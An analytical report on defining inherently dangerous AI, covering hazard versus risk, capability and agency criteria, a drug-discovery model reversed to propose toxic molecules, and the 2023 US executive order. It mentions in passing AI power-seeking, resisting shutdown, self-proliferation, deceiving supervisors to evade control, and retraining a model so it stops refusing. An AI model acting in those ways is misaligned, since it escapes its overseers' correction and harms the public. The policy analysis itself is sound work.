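# Should easily elicited biological and cyber skills count in defining an inherently dangerous AI?

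## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety sometimes call a system dangerous in itself, apart from any particular use of it, but "inherently dangerous AI" has no agreed definition. Some look at how the system behaves, or at the goals behind its behaviour. Others also count what it can do, above all whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Related terms ("intrinsically dangerous", "hazard", "dangerous capability") vary in meaning from one document to the next.

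Two imaginary systems illustrate the disagreement. The skilled system would never start an attack, but if a user asks in the right way, it can guide them through one, answering questions and correcting mistakes until the attack works. The hostile system has the goal of hurting people, but its plans fail and its code does not run. A definition that looks only at goals would count only the hostile system as inherently dangerous, even though only the skilled one would be useful to someone who wanted to kill a great many people.

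### What a system can do, and what it would do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) says developers should ask two questions about every powerful model: whether it can cause extreme harm, and whether it would. The paper proposes dangerous-capability evaluations to test what the model can do, and alignment evaluations to test its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice.

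Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, political strategy and self-proliferation (a model's ability to break out of its environment and run copies of itself). The two most relevant here are cyber and weapons skills. A model has the cyber skill if it can find vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them and act sensibly once inside a network. It has the weapons skill if it could, for instance, assemble a biological weapon with human help or give usable instructions for one. Both definitions allow for a person doing the rest of the work, and Shevlane and colleagues add that a user can sometimes supply capabilities the model lacks. A model can therefore be dangerous in their sense without being able to carry out a whole attack by itself.

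They also offer a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". (Misalignment means that a model's goals or conduct depart from what its makers or users intended.) The rule tests what the model can do and assumes the worst about whether it would do it, so the skilled system counts as highly dangerous even though it would never cause harm on its own initiative. The threshold is high, however, because extreme harm means damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. The rule is also an instruction to developers about precautions, which is weaker than a definition.

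Skill and tendency are harder to separate than the two questions suggest. Shevlane and colleagues say alignment tests should check, among other behaviours, whether a model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities. By that standard, a trained refusal is a tendency, and so is its absence. Someone who cares only about behaviour could therefore call the skilled system dangerous because it complies too readily. This brings the two camps closer, but it does not settle the hard case of a model that refuses every harmful request until somebody retrains it, and then answers them all.

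Values are the goals or preferences that people infer from a system's behaviour to explain why it acts similarly across many situations. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, defines alignment as fitting AI to intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. One reason may be that values are hard to measure. The paper reports that different tests of a system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the test's design. A definition of danger based on values has the same measurement problem.

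Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show a skill that it has. It can be as simple as rewording a request, or it can involve connecting the model to software tools or training it further on new examples. A skill is easily elicited if many people have the money, time and expertise needed to elicit it. The word "easily" matters because an engineer with enough data and further training could teach a dangerous skill to a great many models that never had it, and most of the danger would then come from the engineer.

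A safeguard is anything that keeps a skill from being used. Some safeguards are inside the model, such as trained refusal, and others are outside it, such as a filter that screens requests or a rule about who may have an account. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader phrase "risk management measure" for anything meant to lower risk, and counts the shortcomings of such measures as possible sources of risk. Song and colleagues distinguish the model, which is the engine, from the system, which is the engine together with interfaces, content filters and other parts. They note that an outside filter that blocks questions about bioweapons is classified differently depending on whether it counts as part of the system. A company may thus offer a safe system built on a model that would be unsafe alone. Anyone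 can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, and the download does not include the outside filter.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other means they have. Marginal risk, a closely related idea, is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and information already make possible. A model might provide a lot of information about virology, but nothing that a determined attacker couldn't find in a good library.

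### What "inherent" means

Chemical safety distinguishes hazard from risk. A sealed drum of poison, for example, is a serious hazard but a small risk while the seal holds. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, defines *hazard* in its compendium of terms as the inherent properties that make a substance or process capable of harming living things or the environment, depending on the degree of exposure. *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, from the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee, also treats hazard as an inherent property, and uses "risk" for the probability and severity of harm once someone or something is exposed to the hazard under stated conditions.

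Neither definition requires that any harm has happened yet, and neither mentions a motive. A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, which a drum of dangerous chemicals has even while it is sealed.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, carried this vocabulary over to AI. They define an inherent hazard as one that a system inherently or characteristically poses, and their example is again the dangerous material in a chemical plant. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or other systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. They combine the terms in what they call a notional equation:

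Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, not that anyone should put numbers in. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less poisonous chemicals, the exposure by building far from any town, or the workers' vulnerability by giving them protective clothing. A longer version of the formula divides the product by the ability to cope after an accident.

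In the equation, a skilled system on a disconnected computer in a locked room has almost no exposure, because it has no users, and so it poses almost no risk. Opening it to a million users greatly increases exposure; Shevlane and colleagues describe deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the outside world. Patched software and stocks of vaccine lower the vulnerability of possible victims. The system's skill is the same in all these cases. If "inherent" means what it means in chemistry, the skill looks like the hazard, and the locked room limits exposure.

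Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the definition mainly to goals, although it also has room for skills. When they match the branches of safety research to the terms of the equation, they give alignment the job of reducing "inherent model hazards", with power-seeking, dishonesty and hazardous goals as the examples. They assign malicious applications of AI to a different branch, which deals with the wider social system. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) divides the work in much the same way and describes alignment as making systems "inherently less hazardous". The definition seems a better guide than this division, because the same list of terms defines a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, which makes sense only if something can be a hazard before there is any intent.

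*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reports that writing on AI often uses "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although each has its own meaning in the field it came from. Some disagreements over whether a model "is dangerous" may arise only because one side is talking about hazard and the other about risk.

### Dynamite without a match

Karl von Wendt (2022), in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, asked what a worldwide law against "dangerous AI" should say. He suggested seven properties that an inspector could in principle measure, including the breadth of a system's capabilities, the quality of its knowledge of the world, its computing power, and its awareness of itself as part of the situation it is planning for. He deliberately left out connection to the outside world, whether through the internet, sensors, robots or conversation.

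He reasoned that an AI that would be dangerous with such a connection is also dangerous without one, because somebody could connect it tomorrow, accidentally or deliberately, without changing the system itself. People call dynamite dangerous even when no burning match is near it. Cutting off access is a way to contain a dangerous AI, but he considered this method inherently insecure.

A commenter rejected the comparison with dynamite, which has its explosive potential from the moment it leaves the factory and then stays chemically inert. The commenter argued that a learning machine builds up its potential for harm over a long history of contact with the world, so connection is part of how it becomes dangerous. Von Wendt answered that he had never meant dynamite as a model of AI. He only wanted to show that people rightly call an inert lump dangerous because it will do harm under certain circumstances,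 even if a child could in principle play with it unharmed.

The commenter has a point about systems that keep learning after release, since inspecting them at release would not show what they later become. The point is weaker for a model whose training is over, because the skill is already in its parameters, however it got there, and anyone who copies the parameters also copies the skill.

The argument has another gap when applied to biological and cyber skills. Von Wendt was worried about machines that pursue the wrong goals and that nobody can stop, and his list doesn't include weapons knowledge. In his picture, the match that sets off the dynamite is a connection. For a system with these skills, the match is a person making a request, and unlike dynamite, a model can refuse. Anyone who counts such skills as an inherent danger therefore has to account for refusals and other safeguards.

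### The argument for counting skills

The view that an easily elicited dangerous capability is enough to make a system inherently dangerous will go by the name of the capability criterion. It has no known single author. As an argument it needs four premises:

1. Inherent danger is danger that goes wherever the system goes.
2. A skill stored in the model goes with it.
3. Safeguards can be absent, or someone can remove them.
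4. The skill, once used, makes mass harm materially easier.

If all four hold, then a model with such a skill within easy reach is inherently dangerous, whatever the model itself tends to do.

Premise 1 is a choice about how to use words, and the best reason to accept it is the way chemists use "hazard". It allows values to count too, since a model's harmful goals would also go wherever the model went. Under the capability criterion, skill is enough to make an AI inherently dangerous. The criterion leaves open whether harmful goals are also enough, so a person who accepts it can still worry about the hostile system.

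Premise 2 is close to a truism for knowledge that training has stored in a model's parameters. It is weaker when the skill depends on things outside them, such as specialist software, a live database, or an expert who knows which questions to ask. Premise 3 is a factual claim whose truth depends on how the model is released. It is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies. For a model that stays on a company's own computers, it depends on how well the filters work and whether anybody steals the parameters. The condition "easily elicited" belongs with both premises, because it separates a skill that is readily available in the model from one that somebody would have to add.

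The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the hardest premise to establish. It requires evidence of uplift in tasks that matter for mass harm. A model's high score on a test of virology knowledge does not show that someone reading its answers could do the laboratory work.

### Two rival views

According to the behaviour criterion, only a system's values or propensities can make it inherently dangerous. People use the word similarly about one another: they wouldn't call a virologist dangerous just for knowing how to make a germ more contagious, but they would if she meant to do it or would tell anyone who asked. In the discussion under von Wendt's essay, another commenter made a similar case for machines, imagining an AI that has human problem-solving ability in most fields but poses no existential threat because it learned to imitate people and keeps behaving like one. The commenter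 conceded that such an AI might not stay that way. A proposal to define dangerous AI by agency, under the label "Property X", is another version of the behaviour criterion.

The comparison with the virologist is imperfect in one respect. Someone may be able to copy a model and retrain it over a weekend until it stops refusing, while leaving its knowledge intact. Nobody can copy the virologist or separate her knowledge from her judgement.

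Under the context criterion, danger lies in how and where a model is used, and a model on its own is not dangerous. The strongest form of this view is that safety is not a property of a model at all. The criterion grew out of the study of industrial disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on that tradition to treat hazards as conditions of a whole system, including the habits and incentives of the organisations that build and run AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept part of this view, describing safety as emerging from many interacting parts, including people and institutions.

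Supporters of the capability criterion can also draw on the same tradition. Disaster researchers prefer designs that have no point of hazard to designs that guard one, and *Unsafe at any AUC* calls the first kind "inherently safe". Applied to a single model, this preference would mean leaving out the dangerous skill, and that advice assumes the skill is a hazard. Shevlane and colleagues argued more directly against rules based only on the setting. They wrote that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a seemingly harmless setting, so regulators need to assess both the setting and the model. A homework helper that can also plan a cyberattack is an example.

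Several objections to the capability criterion come up repeatedly in one form or another:

- The skills that serve an attacker also serve people who develop vaccines or defend networks, so the criterion would brand some of the most useful systems as dangerous.
- If books, search engines and existing software already give an attacker the same help, the model adds nothing and the label misleads.
- How easily someone can elicit a skill depends on prices, tools and the person's own training, and a property that changes with all of these hardly seems inherent.
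- What the public meets is a system with its safeguards in place, and to judge the bare model is to judge something that few people will ever use.
- Heavy retraining may produce what is in effect a new model, whose danger one should not read back into the old one.
- Success in a test may not carry over to a laboratory or a defended network, where equipment, practice and luck also count.

The objections about availability and tests are objections to premise 4, and the one about safeguards is mainly an objection to premise 3. The objection about usefulness doesn't challenge any of the four premises. Poisons and explosives are useful too, and a chemist who calls them hazards is not asking anyone to ban them. Usefulness is a strong argument against a law that would forbid every inherently dangerous system, but a very weak one against describing a system as inherently dangerous.

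### How existing classifications sort the same skills

Catalogues of AI risk differ in where they place biological and cyber skills. The most comprehensive attempt to reconcile them is a repository that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain with colleagues elsewhere. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains with 24 subdomains. It places the subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" under failures and limitations of the AI system, next to the one for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. It lists cyberattacks and weapon development separately, under malicious actors and misuse.

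The repository thus separates having the skill from using it, and separates both from having bad goals. This gives the capability criterion limited support. The dangerous-capabilities entry still includes misuse, since it names malicious people as one route to harm, and Slattery and colleagues state that their domains are not mutually exclusive. The entry also covers skills that a system accesses or that someone provides to it. A model that can attack networks only after a user gives it special tools would fit the entry but fail premise 2.

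Other schemes divide the subject differently. Shevlane and colleagues had earlier listed deception, persuasion, self-proliferation, cyberattacks and weapons together as capabilities. Gipiškis and colleagues put the first three in a chapter on agency and the other two in a later chapter on the impacts of AI, though they warn that their headings are meant to help readers search and are not a taxonomy. Song and colleagues treat the assessment of capability and of propensity as a single area of research.

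*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that used the repository's categories as its questionnaire. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion US dollars.

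Dangerous capabilities ranked at or near the top. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts put the chance that these capabilities would cause catastrophic harm at 21.5% on average (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). They put the chance for cyberattacks and weapons at 21.0%, and the two categories tied on mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, both chances fell to 12%. The experts gave AI that pursues its own goals a lower chance than dangerous capabilities in both scenarios, at about 17% with business as usual and 9% with countermeasures.

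Saeri and colleagues use weapons and cyberattacks, one of the two leading categories, for cases where people deliberately use AI as a tool. The other category, dangerous capabilities, covers "the inherent danger from AI capabilities themselves", which could lead to mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues add that an AI that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

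The 21.5% figure does not measure support for the capability criterion. The experts rated a risk whose description does not contain the word "inherent", and nobody asked them how to define a dangerous system. Some of them clearly had deliberate use in mind. One expert's example of harm from dangerous capabilities was AI-enhanced drone warfare in Ukraine, which by the study's own explanation sounds more like people using a weapon. Only 120 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in the category. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts and have no record as forecasters. When all 272 named the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

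## A definition by agency, and the drug-discovery model it leaves out

Four researchers at Cambridge and Oxford proposed defining dangerous AI by agency, under the label "Property X", in *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023). They divide the sources of danger into the AI system, its operator and the setting. Terrorists and oppressive governments make dangerous operators, and a failure in defence or medicine can do more harm than a failure elsewhere. The researchers then ask whether some properties make a system more dangerous regardless of operator or setting.

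For Matteucci and colleagues, a system high in Property X acts like an agent with goals, plans far ahead, and has what they call strategic awareness, meaning that it understands the world in terms of power and of what it could influence. The worry comes from older work on goal-seeking machines. Some steps, such as acquiring resources or preventing a shutdown, help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well enough may take them even though nobody asked it to. Matteucci and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. A system that seeks power tries to increase its own capabilities, and a more capable system probably understands the world better, which could help it seek power more effectively.

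### Capability on one axis, Property X on the other

They place future AI systems on a chart, with capability on the vertical axis and Property X on the horizontal axis. The dangerous region is where both are high, and they argue that nobody should build a system there before researchers have solved the alignment problem.

The paper explains the chart by comparing AI with electricity. Capability corresponds to total generating capacity, and Property X to carbon emissions. Clean power doesn't harm the climate even in large amounts, and a few coal plants do little harm, but a large amount of coal power changes the climate. Perfect carbon capture would correspond to solving alignment, since it would give people the energy without the emissions. Until that exists, a government can limit total power or push producers towards cleaner sources. For AI, this suggests capping capability, capping Property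 X, or continuing alignment research while slowing progress or steering projects towards designs low in Property X. The paper mostly explores steering projects towards such designs. It argues that systems low in Property X could deliver most of the benefits people hope for from advanced AI, and drug discovery is one of its examples.

The analogy explains the chart well, but it also shows a limit. Carbon emissions measure only one danger of power generation. A hydroelectric dam emits very little carbon but can still drown a town if it bursts. Similarly, a low score on Property X would show that a system is unlikely to pursue its own goals, but not whether it is dangerous for some other reason.

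Matteucci and colleagues rated seven systems themselves. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, scored "None/Low" because it has no agency, makes no long-term plans and works in a narrow field. Facial recognition and Tesla's self-driving software also scored "None/Low", and a simulated worm scored "Low". The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored "Low/Medium", and CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored "Medium". GATO, a single model that handles many kinds of task, scored "High" because it plans and shows strategic awareness in each.

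A "High" rating does not by itself put GATO in the dangerous region, which also requires great capability. The paper is not entirely consistent about this, since the traits themselves are intrinsically dangerous in its abstract, while in a later passage intrinsic danger comes from the combination of capability and Property X. Neither of the two imaginary systems from the start of this report qualifies on the later account, because the skilled system has no goals and the hostile system is too incompetent to achieve its own. A definition by agency is therefore narrower than a definition by bad values, and it already gives capability a role. But that capability is general competence across many tasks, and a specific skill with pathogens or toxic chemicals doesn't count for much.

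They also admit that the cluster has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They expect experts' judgements of systems to agree closely, but the paper doesn't test this, and the four researchers rated the seven systems themselves. They argue that policy can start from a vague cluster and improve the measurements along the way. That seems reasonable for deciding which systems to examine more closely, but less so for deciding which to ban.

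### What the definition sets aside

Matteucci and colleagues exclude systems that are low in Property X to keep the analysis narrow, though they accept that such systems could be hazardous in dangerous environments. They also say that regulators should consider how people might use a system as well as its intrinsic traits.

Still, the exclusion is hard to reconcile with their own terms. They too divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and they use "hazard" for whatever in the system might make it intrinsically dangerous. So a system low in Property X that becomes dangerous in the wrong surroundings must already contain some hazard, though the paper doesn't name one. A skill is the obvious candidate, because it also remains when one ignores the operator and the setting.

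### The drug-discovery experiment

In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new medicines, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted to know how people might misuse drug-discovery software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that chief executive Sean Ekins and senior scientist Fabio Urbina decided to find out with their own program.

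The program proposes new molecules and scores them, normally marking down any it predicts to be toxic. For the experiment, the team had it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on a computer several years old, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical weapons absent from the model's training data, and many new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina told Scientific American that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before", except that the team had been looking for medicines in the earlier runs.

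Urbina and Ekins published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of the Swiss laboratory that hosts the conference. They deliberately kept the details vague. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides that reprints the commentary, Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then cut more.

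In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post written soon after publication, Ekins called the work "incredibly preliminary". The team didn't make or test any of the molecules, or check whether anyone could make the new ones. The claim that some of the new molecules are more toxic than existing weapons therefore rests entirely on the model's predictions. According to the commentary, producing a harmful substance also still takes some expertise in chemistry or toxicology.

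*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, argues that the experiment demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a model, and that this ease is the hazard, whether or not the particular molecules are toxic. This is mostly right, but redirecting a model is only a hazard if its predictions are reasonably good. A model that was wrong about toxicity would produce 40,000 useless designs. The best evidence that the predictions were good is that the model generated real chemical weapons that weren't in its training data. Ekins treated that as validation and as the moment to stop. It shows that the search can find dangerous molecules, although it doesn't show how many of the new ones are dangerous.

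The change took more work and expertise than popular accounts suggest. The team also trained the model on public data and chose how to score the results, and its members had built the program and had long experience in the field. Chris von Csefalvay, a critic of the commentary, thought it made the change sound harder than it was. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), he wrote that nearly everyone in computational drug design already knew that an algorithm for avoiding toxicity can be reversed in a few hours and at little cost. The skill was easy to elicit for people with that training. Whether "many people" could do it depends on how many have the training, or on whether newer tools make it unnecessary.

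The group has repeated the warning several times, first in a letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), and later in recommendations that included waiting lists for access, more ethics training and keeping a human in the loop. In *There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?* (2023), Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues described a "déjà vu moment" as they raised the same worry about models that design proteins. They complained that the papers introducing two such models, ProtGPT2 and ProGen, showed no sign that the developers had thought about misuse. They also pointed out that these developers had gone further than the drug-discovery team by making some of the new proteins, for harmless purposes, and finding that they worked.

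Ekins was still presenting the case to a US government seminar in July 2024, as the slides of Ekins (2024), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, show. He has become less sure that it was right to do the work. In his National Academies slides, he asks whether it should have been published at all, and whether restrictions on AI might turn into a broader attack on science. The group's concern throughout is with models that do what people ask, and none of these statements relies on a system with goals of its own.

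### Is a skill without agency only a tool?

The drug-discovery model looks like a counterexample to any definition that requires agency. It had no goals beyond a scoring rule, no plans and no awareness of its situation. It would surely score about the same as AlphaFold on the scale that put AlphaFold at "None/Low". The screening that Matteucci and colleagues propose would probably miss it too, because it runs on an old desktop computer. They want regulators to test for Property X only in systems that already look highly capable, judging by signs such as computing power, number of parameters and amount of data, because the tests would be costly and intrusive.

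A defender of the definition could answer that a person supplied the aim. The software searched for toxic molecules because Urbina and Ekins told it to, and a drill doesn't become a dangerous agent when a burglar uses it. Chris Bassil, a cancer researcher, made this argument a month after the experiment appeared, in the Asimov Press essay *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. He points out that poisons and medicines are often the same substances. Doctors developed some of the first chemotherapy drugs after seeing what mustard gas did to soldiers' blood. Bassil thinks that when we attach moral values to molecules or software, we lose sight of the people who decide how to use them.

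He is right about blame. If someone used such a program to kill, no sensible court would acquit the killer because the software had proposed the poison. Even so, the user may not bear all the blame. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues that researchers, institutions, funders and governments share responsibility for research that can be used for good or harm, and that none of them has full control.

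But a thing can be dangerous without being to blame for the harm. Explosives have no aims either, and people lock them up. In the experiment, the people contributed an aim and some expertise, and the model contributed the molecules. Someone with the same aim and only a word processor would not have produced them. The model is also more specific than most tools. A computer helps equally with tax returns and poisons, whereas a model that has learned what makes a molecule toxic contains the knowledge a poisoner needs.

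One could object that the model itself had no ability to design weapons, and that its users had the ability when they worked with it. In an essay on AI and biosecurity in Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), the philosopher Alex John London shows that this kind of dispute can depend on whether "ability" means a task that people can use a system to perform or an internal capacity that lets the system perform it. London was writing about language models, and he suspected that people were too quick to infer an internal capacity from the fact that a system could be used for a task. The first meaning is almost enough for the capability criterion, because the harm to a victim doesn't depend on how the software works. The second matters for the premise that the skill goes wherever the model goes. That premise seems to hold here, because anyone who copied the software would also copy the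 link it had learned between a molecule's structure and its toxicity.

The experiment also undermines the idea that a system's aims are its most inherent part. The scoring rule was the closest thing this model had to a preference. It worked a little like a safeguard while it penalized toxicity, but the team reversed it with little trouble. The model's knowledge about toxicity took far more data and work to build, and it served the new aim as well as the old one. If "inherent" means hard to separate from the system, this model's skill was more inherent than its preference. That may not be true of a large model trained to refuse some requests, whose preferences could be harder to remove.

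The blogger Beren offers a better defence of the agency criterion than the comparison with a drill. He distinguishes misuse from takeover by an autonomous system, which he says needs both broad knowledge and agency. He grants that a malicious user could ask a perfectly obedient model to design a terrible virus, but he thinks existing law and institutions can broadly handle misuse, as they do with other technologies. On this view, Property X deserves its own name because an autonomous system would be a danger nobody had chosen to create, and the police could not arrest or deter it.

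This is a good reason to study the two dangers separately, but a weaker reason to call only one of them inherent. The drug-discovery model, Beren's own example, was fully aligned with its users and still dangerous. Solving alignment would make the chart's high-capability, high-agency region safe, but it would not make that model any safer. Confidence in existing law is also more justified for small crimes than for large ones, since punishment after an attack that killed thousands would come too late to help.

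### Nobody made anything

The reply that nothing left the computer is harder to answer. It challenges the capability criterion's fourth premise, about making mass harm easier, because a list of predicted poisons is far from being a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what works in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation might be premature. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

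Von Csefalvay was more dismissive. He wrote that such models can't reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost, and that they capture only part of what a weapon would need. He also argued that the marginal risk is low because attackers have little reason to want new agents when the old ones are lethal enough.

Where later assessments bear on chemistry, they have tended to agree with him. VCDNP's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), an expert survey from a disarmament centre in Vienna, discusses chemical weapons under the heading "Incremental Gains, Not A Revolution". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the published literature that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for more rigorous studies of future ones. That conclusion is almost two years old, which is a long time in this field.

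The experiment is strong evidence for part of the capability criterion and weak evidence for the rest. It shows that a system with no agency can have a harmful skill, and that trained people can elicit it easily. The company controlled access to its own program and had licensed it to no one, but similar open-source software was available, so restricting that one program would not have kept the method out of reach. It remains unproven that the skill makes mass harm materially easier, so under a strict reading of the criterion, the drug-discovery model might qualify but has not been shown to. The definition by agency is still inadequate, because if the molecules had turned out to be easy to make and as toxic as predicted, the model would have been extremely dangerous without scoring any higher on Property X.

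### The price of each definition

A definition by agency has the advantage of leaving ordinary scientific software alone. It focuses on systems that might resist control, a problem nobody can solve by finding and stopping a malicious user. But it leaves out specialised tools, where some people see the greater risk of misuse. *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (The Decoder, 2025), written by bioterrorism researchers, describes specialised life-science systems as more worrying than the chatbots of the time. The vocabulary has shifted in the same direction. Matteucci and colleagues wrote about "systems of concern", while Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, apply "of concern" to a model's capabilities.

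The drawback of the capability criterion is its breadth. According to a summary of the experiment on the charity website Giving Compass, a system accurate enough to identify safe drugs will "inherently" also be good at identifying dangerous ones. If so, much of the pharmaceutical industry's software would count as inherently dangerous, and the better a program was at protecting patients from side effects, the more dangerous it would be. Von Csefalvay feared that publicity of this kind would lead to rules that hamper honest chemists without stopping a determined attacker. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), which favours government oversight of some biological models, likewise warns that trying to control a "vast swath" of AI research would probably do more harm than good.

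The remedy is to follow the fourth premise and reserve the label for models that would give real help towards mass harm. That would exclude most toxicity predictors, and perhaps the drug-discovery model too. It would also make the criterion much harder to apply, because evaluators would have to find out whether a model's molecules would help anyone cause such harm, rather than just count them.

Agency still matters under the capability criterion because it can remove the need for human expertise. Urbina and Ekins pointed out that the person in their experiment had also exercised restraint, and asked what would happen if a malicious person took over or no person was involved. They thought a machine that designed, made and tested molecules by itself was within reach. *AI and biosecurity* suggests that oversight may need to extend to models that can run laboratory experiments on their own, even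 if nobody trained them on biological data.

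## Two legal definitions: the US order of 2023 and the EU rules for general-purpose models

US and EU officials have each written a legal definition of AI models that could do very serious harm. Both definitions are limited to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, so neither would have covered the drug-discovery program. They differ on whether a dangerous skill is enough for a general-purpose model to meet the definition.

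President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. The order introduces the term "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). "Dual-use" usually describes things with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many purposes.

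### The order's definition, clause by clause

The definition first describes the kind of model it covers. The model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (it learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, so nobody has to label the data by hand). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. These criteria, which don't concern danger, limit the definition to models like those behind the big chatbots and leave out most specialised scientific software.

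The next clause is about what the model can do. It must show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or it must be a model that someone "could easily modify" to perform that well, in the order's sense if not its exact grammar. Three examples follow:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
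- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The words "such as" introduce the examples, so other tasks could count too. In each case, the task poses the serious risk, and the model only has to be good at it. A model can meet the definition even if nobody has used it for harm and it has no tendency to cause harm.

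The weapons example sets a fairly high bar, which a good mark in a virology exam would not meet by itself. The wording requires evidence of uplift, so it already leaves some room for the objection about marginal risk. This requirement is close to the capability criterion's fourth premise, that the skill makes mass harm materially easier. However, the order doesn't define "substantially" or explain how to measure uplift.

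The clause about easy modification plays a similar role to "easily elicited" in the capability criterion, but it covers more models. The capability criterion requires a skill that the model already has, while the order also covers a model that lacks the skill if somebody could easily add it. A general model trained on no virology papers might qualify if cheap retraining on them would make it good at helping people produce weapons. Here too the order gives no figure for cost, time or expertise, although what is easy for a company's engineers may be impossible for most other people.

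Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still counts even if its developer supplies it with safeguards that "attempt to prevent users" from exploiting its dangerous skills. This puts the capability criterion into law, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons still has the skill that brought it under the definition. The sentence contains no exception for a safeguard that is certain to work, though one could argue that the word "attempt" leaves room for one.

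### Evading human control

The third example comes closer to describing behaviour. A machine that deceives its supervisors seems to have bad aims, or at least bad habits, and the behaviour criterion was made for such machines. But "permitting the evasion" could refer either to a model that escapes its operators or to a person who uses a model to hide something from an inspector.

Even on the first reading, a tendency to deceive isn't enough, because the general clause still requires "high levels of performance". A model that constantly tried to trick its supervisors and always failed would not qualify. Shevlane and colleagues also listed deception as a capability. In practice, an evaluator could hardly study this skill without learning something about the tendency, because the evidence would come from watching what the model does when it has a chance to deceive.

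The two legal definitions therefore classify the imaginary systems from the start of this report in the opposite way to a definition based on values. They cover the skilled system if it is large and general enough, but not the hostile system, because it is too incompetent.

### What a company had to do

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on dual-use foundation models, but did not ban them. It based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how they protected those parameters, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour. Until official testing guidance was ready, the reports had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, software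 vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

These duties fit the definition well. If a model is dangerous wherever its parameters are, the government has good reason to ask who has them and whether a thief could get them. The objection about usefulness has little force against a reporting rule like this, because a company whose model was excellent at both vaccine design and weapon design would only have had to send in reports.

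### Computing power in place of skill

The reporting duty also applied to companies that only intended to develop such a model, and nobody can test the skills of a model that doesn't exist yet. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting, and set interim ones based on computing power, or "compute". Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

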